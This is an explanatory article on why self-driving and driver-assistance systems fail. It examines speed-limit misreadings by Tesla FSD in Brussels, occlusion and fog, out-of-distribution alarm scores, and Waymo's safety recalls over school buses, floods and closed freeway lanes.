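All three cars met the 90% standard by distance, yet the MG was wrong at about one change in four. Both figures can be correct, as an invented route shows. Suppose a 100 km route has 20 speed limits, and the car misses five short zones of 1.5 km each. It shows the wrong limit for 7.5 km, so its accuracy is

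(100 − 7.5) / 100 = 92.5% by distance

(20 − 5) / 20 = 75% by event

An average zone on this route is 5 km long, so the missed ones are unusually short. The MG was wrong for 8.7% of the distance and at 25.7% of the changes. If its errors began only at changes, an average error lasted about a third as long as an average zone (8.7/25.7 = 0.34). For the BMW, the figure is about a sixth. The zones the MG got wrong must therefore also be unusually short, unless the car usually corrected itself soon after the sign.

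The approval test thus gives most weight to long stretches with one limit, such as motorways, and least to places where the limit changes often. It shares a weakness with average test scores, in which rare scenes hardly count. Counting events is also an incomplete measure, because it treats a wrong limit that lasts five seconds the same as one that lasts ten minutes and ignores the size of the error. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually out by 10 mph, whereas the BMW was out by much more.

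Al-Ani thinks systems should have to be right at no fewer than 90% of changes, a standard that only the BMW met, by a narrow margin. Thatcham wants regulators to use both measures. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has begun to check speed-limit accuracy on real roads.

### Camera errors and map errors

A wrong speed limit on the dashboard can come from the camera or the map. The camera may miss a sign, misread it or pick up one meant for another road. The map may be out of date or lack a temporary limit. Training on more pictures of signs won't correct an old map, so the two kinds of error need different fixes.

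Thatcham's overall scores don't separate these causes, but Al-Ani gave an example of each. The Tesla did worse in the countryside, where its map data were poorer, and it had trouble with LED signs, probably because of its camera.

When the sources disagree, the software can't always rely on the same one. The choice should depend on which lane the sign faces, whether the sign looks temporary and when the map was last updated.

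All three cars sometimes showed limits that don't legally exist in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, as Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports. Some of these may have been correct readings of signs on private land, such as a 5 mph sign in a car park. If the system controls the cruise speed, a false limit can make the car brake or accelerate suddenly. Al-Ani recommends filtering out any reading that isn't a legal limit in the country, according to Fleetpoint. This would be easy and would remove the oddest errors, but it wouldn't catch a 50 shown where the limit is 30, because both are legal limits.

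### A 30 sign and a 50 limit in Brussels

That error occurred repeatedly in a Belgian test of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system does most of the driving, but the driver has to pay attention and remains responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026, and Flanders later did the same. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Belgium's Tesla FSD tests surpass 2,000 km, testing fleet adds more units* that Tesla planned to drive 5,000 km in Belgium before the Flemish approval to map the differences between Flemish and Dutch roads.

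In July 2026, Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a new Tesla Model 3 for about 400 km over three days. Much of the test took place on 29 stretches of road in the Brussels region with a 30 km/h limit. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of them (55%).

Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) gives an average speed of 44 km/h for those 16 stretches. According to Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu*, the group calculated this by averaging the highest speed the car reached on each stretch. The car's actual average speed there must have been lower.

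In many cases, the car's screen briefly displayed the 30 sign the car had just passed. A few seconds later, without another sign, the displayed limit changed to 50, and the car chose its speed accordingly. The displayed limit was wrong on about 90% of the stretches. The testers had set the car to allow no excess over the limit, so they hadn't told it to drive faster.

Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that an ordinary sign reader in a Citroën C3 recognized every sign on the same routes and kept showing 30, so unclear signs can't explain the Tesla's speeding. When the Tesla displayed the 30 sign, it had found and identified the sign correctly but failed to apply the limit.

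Tesla has not explained the cause. The software may have used an old limit from its map instead of the one on the sign. It may also have treated the limit as ending at the next junction, which is correct for an ordinary Belgian speed-limit sign but not for a zone sign. The Czech transport ministry had earlier raised concerns about a function that can follow the speed of surrounding traffic when the software has low confidence in a limit, but that function alone wouldn't explain why the screen showed 50. More training pictures of 30 signs would not fix any of these faults.

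The car had similar trouble with other local rules. It exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 5 of 12 residential zones. It never showed the correct limit on the six cycle streets tested, where Belgian law limits cars to 30 km/h and forbids them to overtake cyclists. It also tried several times to overtake, and the driver sometimes had to intervene. Johanna.be praised the car's general behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and noted that it often gave way to them.

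This was a small test by a campaigning group, using one car and one version of the software. With 29 stretches, the 55% figure has a margin of error of about 17 points, even if the stretches were a random sample of Brussels streets. But a 90% rate of wrong displays is too high to be due to chance, and the Citroën is a useful comparison.

RDW replied that it would consider the report when monitoring the system, and that it could draw no conclusion without a thorough evaluation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry called Full Self-Driving "a learning system" and stressed that the driver "remains 100% responsible". Drivers who know the street can correct the car, but those who don't know it and missed the sign will probably trust the 50 on the screen.

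The approval rested on much more driving than Johanna.be's test. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with it in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. These figures concern overall safety, and a car can exceed a 30 km/h limit many times without causing an incident. Dutch driving also can't show how the system handles Belgian rules for cycle streets.

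Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions about the Belgian test. In a study published earlier in September, it said that cars using Full Self-Driving do not speed excessively and match the speed of the traffic around them. That could be consistent with Johanna.be's results, because the surrounding traffic may also be driving too fast in a 30 zone. Tesla's evidence for EU approval compares collision rates with and without the system on similar types of road. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39* that these fleet-wide comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Drivers may use the system mainly where driving is easy, which would make it look safer than it is.

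## 2024 to 2026: Hidden objects, blinded cameras and alarms for unfamiliar input

The Tesla in Brussels had a clear view of the signs it passed. A car's view can be worse in three ways. Another object may hide part of what the car has to recognize, as when a parked van leaves only a cyclist's head and shoulders visible. The object may also be completely hidden, so that the car has to rely on earlier images or allow for something that has never been in view. Finally, low sun, fog or dust may blind the camera. More training pictures can help a great deal with the first problem, but much less with the other two.

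### Recognizing half a car

Web photographs are poor training data for recognizing partly hidden objects. People who photograph a bicycle usually wait until nobody is standing in front of it, and annotators may reject a picture in which a bin hides most of the bicycle. Even the instructions for GeoDE, a dataset intended to show ordinary objects, required photographers to leave nothing in front of the object.

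It's also hard to make up the shortage just by adding examples. If an object has ten parts, there are 252 ways to hide exactly five of them, and each can involve a different obstacle.

Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*. They pasted obstacles over pictures of objects such as cars and aeroplanes, so they knew how much of each object was hidden. They compared VGG, an ordinary network, with their own design, which allows for occlusion. The figures are rounded.

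| Share of the object hidden | VGG, correct | Design that allows for occlusion, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 20% to 40% | 94% | 98% |
| 40% to 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 60% to 80% | 62% | 88% |

The two networks are equally good on whole objects, so an ordinary test wouldn't have shown any difference between them.

The second design treats an object as an arrangement of parts. At each position in the picture, it compares how well the expected part and an obstacle explain the pixels, and uses the better explanation. Suppose each matching part adds 1 to the score for "car", and each patch that looks nothing like the expected part subtracts 2. If four of ten parts are visible and the other six patches count as mismatches, the total is 4 − 12 = −8. If the network attributes those six patches to an obstacle, they add 0 instead of lowering the score, and the total is 4.

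Pasted objects are easier to produce than real street scenes. VGG dates from 2014, and later designs cope better with at least some kinds of occlusion. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out random small squares covering 80% of each ImageNet picture, and the best transformers, a newer type of network, still classified about 60% of the pictures correctly. But scattered squares leave a little of everything visible, whereas a parked van hides one side of a cyclist completely.

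*CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models can infer what is behind an obstacle. Each picture shows objects in a regular pattern, such as rows of bottles, with a box covering some of them, and the model must count them all, including the hidden ones. People made very few errors. All four models, including GPT-4o, now an older model, had trouble even without the box and did worse with it. Because these models are weak at counting anyway, the increase in errors with the box is a better measure of the effect of occlusion than the total number of errors.

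### An officer behind a truck

On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. Once the intersection looked clear, the car pulled out and collided with a vehicle that came from behind a large obstruction. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* gives this account, summarizing Waymo's filing for safety recall 26E087. A crash report from Austin, Texas, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, probably describes the same collision, though the day is blacked out. The report lists a speed of 8 mph, property damage and no reported injuries.

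The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The defect is a failure to stay stopped after correctly stopping for a hand signal, according to the regulator's summary, reported in 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). It affects software from before 17 September 2026. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. An earlier recall also concerned cars that moved off too soon, in that case after correctly stopping for school buses, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

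In Austin, the car seems to have recognised the officer's hand signal, although hand signals are much rarer than red lights and have no standard shape or colour. The software then failed to use that signal correctly once the officer was out of sight. It may have dropped the officer from its list of objects, or kept the officer on the list and still treated an empty intersection as permission to go. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, Waymo doesn't explain which part of the software it changed.

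A rough calculation shows why the car should have waited. Suppose that officers hold traffic for 20 seconds on average, and that a signal is equally likely to end at any moment. The chance that it still applies after t seconds out of view is

exp(−t/20)

After three seconds behind a truck, that is 86%. Waiting for another look at the officer would delay the car by a few seconds, while leaving risks a collision. But a car that obeys an old signal forever will block the road after the officer has left, so the memory needs a rule for when it expires.

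Keeping track of a hidden person who moves is harder because the car also has to widen the area where that person might be. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 metres per second and disappears behind a van for two seconds could be anywhere within 2.8 metres of the last known position. Uber's car in Tempe, by contrast, lost its record of a pedestrian because the label it assigned to that person kept changing.

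Memory is no help with a person the car has never seen. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, and federal investigators opened an inquiry, recorded in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The child had come from behind a parked SUV, according to press reports. All a car can do about such a child in advance is to drive slowly where one might appear. Suppose the child steps out 10 metres ahead and the car starts to brake 0.2 seconds later, at 7 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

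speed × 0.2 + speed² / (2 × 7)

The car needs 11.0 metres to stop from 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) and hits the child, but from 30 km/h it needs only 6.6 metres and stops in time.

### When the camera is blinded

Objects can also disappear because the camera stops producing a usable picture. Fog is the easiest case to calculate. The contrast between an object and its background falls with distance d:

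contrast = original contrast × exp(−3d/V)

V is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. If the visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 22% of its contrast, and one 80 metres ahead keeps 9%. A driver at 100 km/h who takes a second to react needs roughly 83 metres to stop. Training on foggy pictures can teach a network to use faint contrast better, but beyond some distance no usable contrast remains.

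In October 2024, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into four crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, in conditions including glare, fog and airborne dust. One person died and another was injured. It then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, in which it gathers evidence to decide whether to seek a recall. NHTSA estimates that 3.2 million cars are affected and is looking at six more recent incidents.

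Full Self-Driving relies only on cameras. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added what it calls a degradation detection system, software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, this software either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. In additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, Full Self-Driving also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

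The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the warning software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had been running it. In March 2026 the regulator still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Nine crashes among millions of cars don't show whether Full Self-Driving is more dangerous in fog than a human driver, who can also be blinded by the sun. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The findings are better evidence about the warnings than about the crash rate. A supervised system depends on a driver who knows when to take over, and in these cases the driver had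 almost no notice.

In its follow-up letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and requests any tests of how this affected drivers. It also asks how many pictures of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test its warning software. The answer would show whether these conditions were scarce in the data.

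The letter also lists public statements by Tesla and asks whether each is accurate. Chief executive Elon Musk had written that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla had until 12 August to respond.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Musk argues that cars can drive using only cameras because humans drive with two eyes and a brain, on roads designed for people who see. He has also argued since 2021 that adding other sensors is a problem because the software has to choose between conflicting readings. Cameras give far more detail than radar, so he thinks it is better to improve the cameras than to combine the two. False radar signals had made some Teslas brake for bridges. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car, and a big fleet supplies a lot of training data.

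Tesla tries to reduce the effect of glare with what it calls direct photon counting, which gives the network the camera's raw measurements. Cameras normally process these measurements into a picture suitable for people, which can merge the brightest tones into one white area. A network that receives the raw measurements may still find differences within that area. According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare. In the July letter, NHTSA asks for tests and for a list of the cars and software versions that use the method. Raw measurements can't help where light has overwhelmed the sensor or where fog has scattered the light before it reached the lens.

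Developers who combine sensors, such as Waymo, answer that different sensors fail in different conditions. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass almost undisturbed through fog droplets about a hundredth of a millimetre wide. Visible light has a wavelength much shorter than the droplets' width, so they scatter it. Lidar also uses light, so it loses range in fog and dust, but it works well in the dark because it supplies its own light. Radar produces a coarse image and can't read signs.

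Musk's question about which sensor to believe has an answer, but it depends on the weather. Suppose that there is an obstacle ahead in 1% of cases. Radar detects 90% of obstacles and reports one in 1% of clear roads, the camera never reports an obstacle that isn't there, and their errors are independent. Now radar reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds that there is one are

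(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.90 / 0.01) × share of obstacles that the camera misses

If the camera misses 1% of obstacles, as it might in good light, the probability of an obstacle is 0.9%, and the car can reasonably ignore the radar. If it misses 60%, as it might against a low sun, the probability is 35%, and the car should brake. The sensor readings are the same in both cases, so to choose correctly, the software must estimate how reliably the camera can detect obstacles. Tesla's warning software has to make the same estimate. Extra sensors don't remove the need for that software, but they give the car something else to rely on when the software correctly detects that the camera's view is poor.

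Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", among others. NHTSA calls it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for the tests and messages behind it. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone is weak evidence.

Tesla also relies on the size of its fleet. In one of the posts listed in the letter, it wrote that its cars cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that Full Self-Driving can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. At that rate, the fleet drives about 206 million miles a day and would meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about 200 times. Those encounters help only if Tesla finds them in the data, and it had trouble identifying even its own crashes that happened in poor visibility.

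More sensors would not have prevented every case in this section. Neither lidar nor radar can see an officer through a truck.

### Scoring how unfamiliar a picture is

A car could handle many strange situations more safely if its software recognized that they were strange. Researchers have proposed many alarm scores for this purpose. The simplest uses the probabilities that a classifier already produces. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability:

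score = the largest of p_1 to p_K

If the network's confidence falls below a chosen threshold, the system treats the picture as unfamiliar. This often works because confidence tends to be somewhat lower for strange pictures, but training doesn't ensure that it will be.

However, softmax discards the overall level of the scores. If a picture scores 2 for kitchen, 1 for laboratory and 0 for bedroom, softmax gives "kitchen" a probability of 67%. A second picture with scores of 7, 6 and 5 gets the same probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But high scores generally mean that the network has detected many features it learned in training, so the second picture is probably more familiar.

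The energy score keeps this information. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) define it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, in its simplest form, as

energy = −log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

The energy is −log(11.11) = −2.41 for the first picture and −7.41 for the second. Low energy indicates a familiar picture, so the system raises the alarm when the energy is above a threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested both scores on a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They set each threshold so that the system accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, then showed it textures, house numbers, scenes and other unfamiliar images. It wrongly accepted an average of 51% of these with the softmax probability and 33% with the energy score. Training the network further to give a large set of unrelated pictures higher energy reduced the energy score's rate to about 3%.

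The last figure depends on which unrelated pictures the trainers choose, and telling a texture from a photograph of a frog is much easier than telling a new road sign from an old one. The energy score can also fail in the same way as softmax. A ReLU network can give high scores to inputs far from its training data, and high scores lower the energy, so a very strange input could appear very familiar.

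### Finding the strange patch on the road

A score for the whole picture is of little help in detecting a sofa on a normal motorway, because nearly everything in view is familiar. Driving systems therefore often use segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. The software can then calculate a softmax or energy score for each pixel, and a patch of unfamiliar pixels on the road shows where the sofa is.

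Small unfamiliar objects are hard to flag without many false alarms. A picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 2.07 million pixels, and an object of 40 by 40 pixels has 1,600. If the alarm flags 95% of the object's pixels and 5% of the others, it flags 1,520 pixels correctly and 103,600 wrongly, a precision of 1.4%. Many wrong flags lie along the edges of ordinary objects, where the network gives similar probabilities to, for example, a car and the road behind it. Grouping pixels into objects helps to remove these flags, because they form thin strips rather than the fuller shape of an object such as a sofa.

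Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) built a widely used test for such methods, *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. One part has 100 pictures of roads with something unexpected in them, such as an animal. The maximum softmax probability does badly on these pictures, with an average precision of about 28%. To catch 95% of the pixels in the unexpected objects, it has to flag about 72% of the ordinary pixels too.

Newer methods do far better. *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2023) starts from a network that divides the picture into regions and scores each pixel separately for each known class. The scores don't have to add up to 100%, so a pixel can score low for every class, in which case it counts as unfamiliar. The method's average precision is over 90%, and it catches 95% of the unfamiliar pixels while flagging about 5% of the ordinary ones.

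These results are good but don't show how often such an alarm would go off on an ordinary drive, because all 100 pictures contain something strange. The pictures also come from the web, where people are more likely to post a photograph of a striking animal on the road than of a grey piece of tyre.

### One correct alarm in 500

On real roads, most frames from the camera contain nothing unfamiliar. Suppose that an alarm catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and that one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million frames, 100 are unfamiliar and 999,900 are not. The alarm goes off for

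0.95 × 100 = 95 unfamiliar frames

0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995 familiar frames

Of 50,090 alarms, 95 are correct, or about one in 500. At ten frames a second, the system would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one familiar frame in 10,500.

The alarm's accuracy depends just as much on where the car is. If one frame in 100 is unfamiliar, as might happen in a city the car has never visited, only 16% of the same alarm's warnings are correct. Because glare and fog are far more common than sofas on the road, an alarm for a blinded camera should be right more often than one for strange objects, which makes the late warnings in the Tesla crashes harder to excuse.

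If a car brakes hard at a false alarm, the car behind may hit it, and drivers soon ignore a warning that is nearly always wrong. Developers are therefore tempted to raise the alarm threshold, which reduces false alarms but also misses more real dangers. Uber delayed hard braking in its test cars out of concern about false alarms. NHTSA has asked Tesla for details of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including any resulting loss in real detections.

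### Waiting a moment, then slowing down

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several frames. If the software reacts only when five frames in a row are flagged, and errors in different frames are independent, the chance of a false reaction at a given moment falls from 5% to

0.05^5 = 0.00003%

At ten frames a second, that is about one every 90 hours. The chance of catching an unfamiliar object in any particular five frames also falls, from 95% to 77%, but the software has many chances to catch an object that stays in view for several seconds. Waiting for five frames takes half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

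In reality the errors aren't independent, because a puddle that looks strange in one frame usually looks strange in the next. Suppose that after one false flag, each following frame has an 80% chance of another. The chance of five in a row is then

0.05 × 0.8^4 = 2%

so waiting removes little more than half of the false alarms. Tracking can do better than simple counting if it uses what changes as the car moves. A reflection shifts or disappears when the car gets closer, while a solid object grows in the picture at a rate that matches its distance. Lidar or radar can also check whether anything is there.

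The response matters as much as the alarm. If an alarm has a probability p of being right, reacting to it is worthwhile when

p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × cost of a false reaction

With p at one in 527, the harm avoided has to be more than 526 times the cost of a false reaction. Hard braking on a busy motorway will often fail this test. Lifting off the accelerator may pass it, since a false alarm then costs a second or two of travel time. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h also shortens the braking distance by 36%, because that distance depends on the square of the speed:

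1 − (40/50)² = 36%

A car could therefore slow slightly at the first alarm and brake harder only if the object is still there in later frames or another sensor detects it. If it slowed every two seconds, it would be driving slowly all the time, so slowing slightly at each alarm works only after tracking has removed most of the false alarms.

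## 2025 to 2026: Robotaxis at closed roads, work zones and floods

Waymo's robotaxis have detailed maps and the radar and lidar that Tesla leaves out, and remote staff can advise a car when its software can't determine what to do. Waymo still filed safety recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 over school buses, flooded roads, freeway work zones and closed freeway lanes, in addition to the one over an officer's hand signal. For each recall, the company must describe the defect to NHTSA on a standard form. These descriptions are the best public evidence of which part of the software failed.

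### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

American drivers usually have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In its filing for recall 25E084, which NHTSA received in December 2025, Waymo wrote that cars stopped or stopping for such a bus "would proceed again before the school bus had deactivated its flashing lights" or retracted its stop arm.

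The cars had evidently recognized the buses well enough to stop. Waymo had long programmed them not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. A car waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo noticed the first case on 22 September, traced the fault in October and updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

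There were no collisions, but people may still have been in danger. School officials in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it passed the bus.

More cases followed the update, and at least one had a different cause, an error by a human remote assistant. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*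 (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. The update did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update, and nearly a year passed between the update and the inquiry. If, to use invented numbers, there were 40 incidents in the two months before the update and 60 in the twelve months after it, most would have happened after the update even though the monthly rate fell from 20 to 5. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Citations are an incomplete count of incidents, because somebody has to record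 the car and report it.

### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Engadget places the road in San Antonio, Texas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the defect affects faster roads, where a car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

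Slowing down is the right response to a puddle but not to deep water. The two can look alike to a camera, which records the water's surface but not the road beneath it. The car may therefore have recognized the water without a good estimate of its depth. But it had enough information to register a possible danger, and the software still let it continue.

As a first remedy, starting on the day of the incident, Waymo used weather information and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when flooding was more likely. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were still entering flooded streets. In a letter that month, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy.

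### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones near San Francisco

Freeway work zones caused the longest series of failures. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs", Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). There were six such events, all at construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation identified and responded to closures.

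On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction. They drove in from the adjacent lane, between the cones that marked the closure. Elliot Slade, a passenger who went through a work zone in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a work zone and drive through it at speed. It attributed this behavior to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the zone.

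In the first version of this filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and new operating procedures without giving details. The version of 2 July describes an update that recognizes work zones better, gives them more weight than before relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. The update also improves how the car responds to emergency vehicles in work zones. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return of freeway service at the end of July.

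### Eleven more closed lanes

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 5 November, three of the cars drove into a work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, for instance while a crew clears debris. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that the first traffic break he met after moving to California confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

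Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. After further restrictions on 10 and 11 November, the temporary remedy covered all 4,488 vehicles. The formal recall, 26E086, followed on 19 November. The Straits Times quotes Waymo's description of "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, but quotes no cause or final remedy.

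The June update did not solve the problem. The filings include 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These totals aren't enough to measure how much the update helped, because the April to May count may be incomplete (Waymo also refers to unspecified "other events") and Waymo hasn't published how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period.

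On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in every market the same day. It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The California ban will stay in force until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the faults. According to Rivers, freeway rides were still suspended at the end of November and Waymo was working on a final remedy.

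### Which stage failed

In each case a car drove where it should have stopped or stayed out, but the failures arose at different stages of the driving system.

| Failure | What the car did correctly | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084) | Stopped, or began to stop | Prediction, then planning |
| Flooded road (26E026) | Detected water and slowed | Planning, perhaps with a poor estimate of depth |
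| Phoenix work zones (26E035) | Nothing reported | Recognition of ramp-closure signs |
| Bay Area work zones (26E035) | Unclear | Planning, recognition or both |
| Closed lanes in autumn (26E086) | Unclear | Recognition in at least some cases, according to Tiền Phong |

The "and/or" in the work-zone filing matters because the two faults need different remedies. In simplified form, planning software weighs the cost of each option by its probability. Suppose that a car gives a 90% probability to the next lane being closed, that entering a closed lane costs 10 points, and that staying behind some hazard in its own lane costs 12. Entering the closed lane has an expected cost of

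0.90 × 10 = 9 points

which is less than 12, so the car enters a lane that it has correctly recognized as closed. More pictures of cones would hardly help, since even complete certainty would raise the cost only to 10. Raising the penalty for a closed lane to 100 points does help, because the expected cost becomes 90.

The higher penalty also helps keep the car out when recognition is doubtful. At a probability of 20%, the expected penalty for entering is 20 points, and the car stays out. But if the software misses the cones almost entirely and gives a probability of 5%, the expected penalty is only 5 points, and the car drives in. Preventing that requires better recognition or a warning from another source. Raising the penalty too far creates a different problem, because a single stray cone could then stop a car from steering around a real obstacle.

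Waymo's June update changed both recognition and priorities. This fits the company's explanation, but it also means outsiders can't tell which change mattered more. The filing doesn't show how many of the seven Bay Area cars were affected by each cause.

### Why missing training data is only one possibility

Waymo's filings with NHTSA don show whether gaps in the training images caused these failures. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank for the school buses, the floods and the June work zones, and the descriptions of the defects don't mention training data.

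The school-bus failure is the clearest case against that explanation. Cars that had previously waited for school buses began to drive on after Waymo changed its software in August 2025, though the buses had not changed. The new prediction method may have been trained on too few examples of stopped school buses, but the filing does not give this as the cause. A shortage of pictures can't fully explain the flood case, because the car detected the danger.

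A gap in the training data is more plausible for the ramp signs in Phoenix, which are much less common than ordinary exit signs. It is also plausible for traffic breaks, which have no standard layout and may be unknown to drivers from other states. But a fleet of thousands of cars encounters cones and work zones every day. Even if Waymo had plenty of pictures of them, its software might have missed some because of a detection threshold, an outdated map or an obstructed view.

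The filings show that the cars handled rare road situations badly, but they do not establish that distribution shift in the training images was the cause. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many similar closures its training data contained and testing whether adding more reduces the errors.

### The crash record

Waymo's main reply is that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In late 2025, the figure for crashes with serious injuries was 91%. NPR notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

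The comparison divides the number of crashes by the miles the cars drove without a person at the wheel. Waymo then sets this rate against an estimate for human drivers in the cities where it operates, based on police crash reports and mileage statistics:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crash rate / human crash rate)

Waymo's result for rare, severe crashes depends on small numbers. If its cars had one serious crash over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20, the reduction is 95%. Two more Waymo crashes would make it 85%. Deaths are even rarer. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about two deaths in 200 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo had covered by early 2026.

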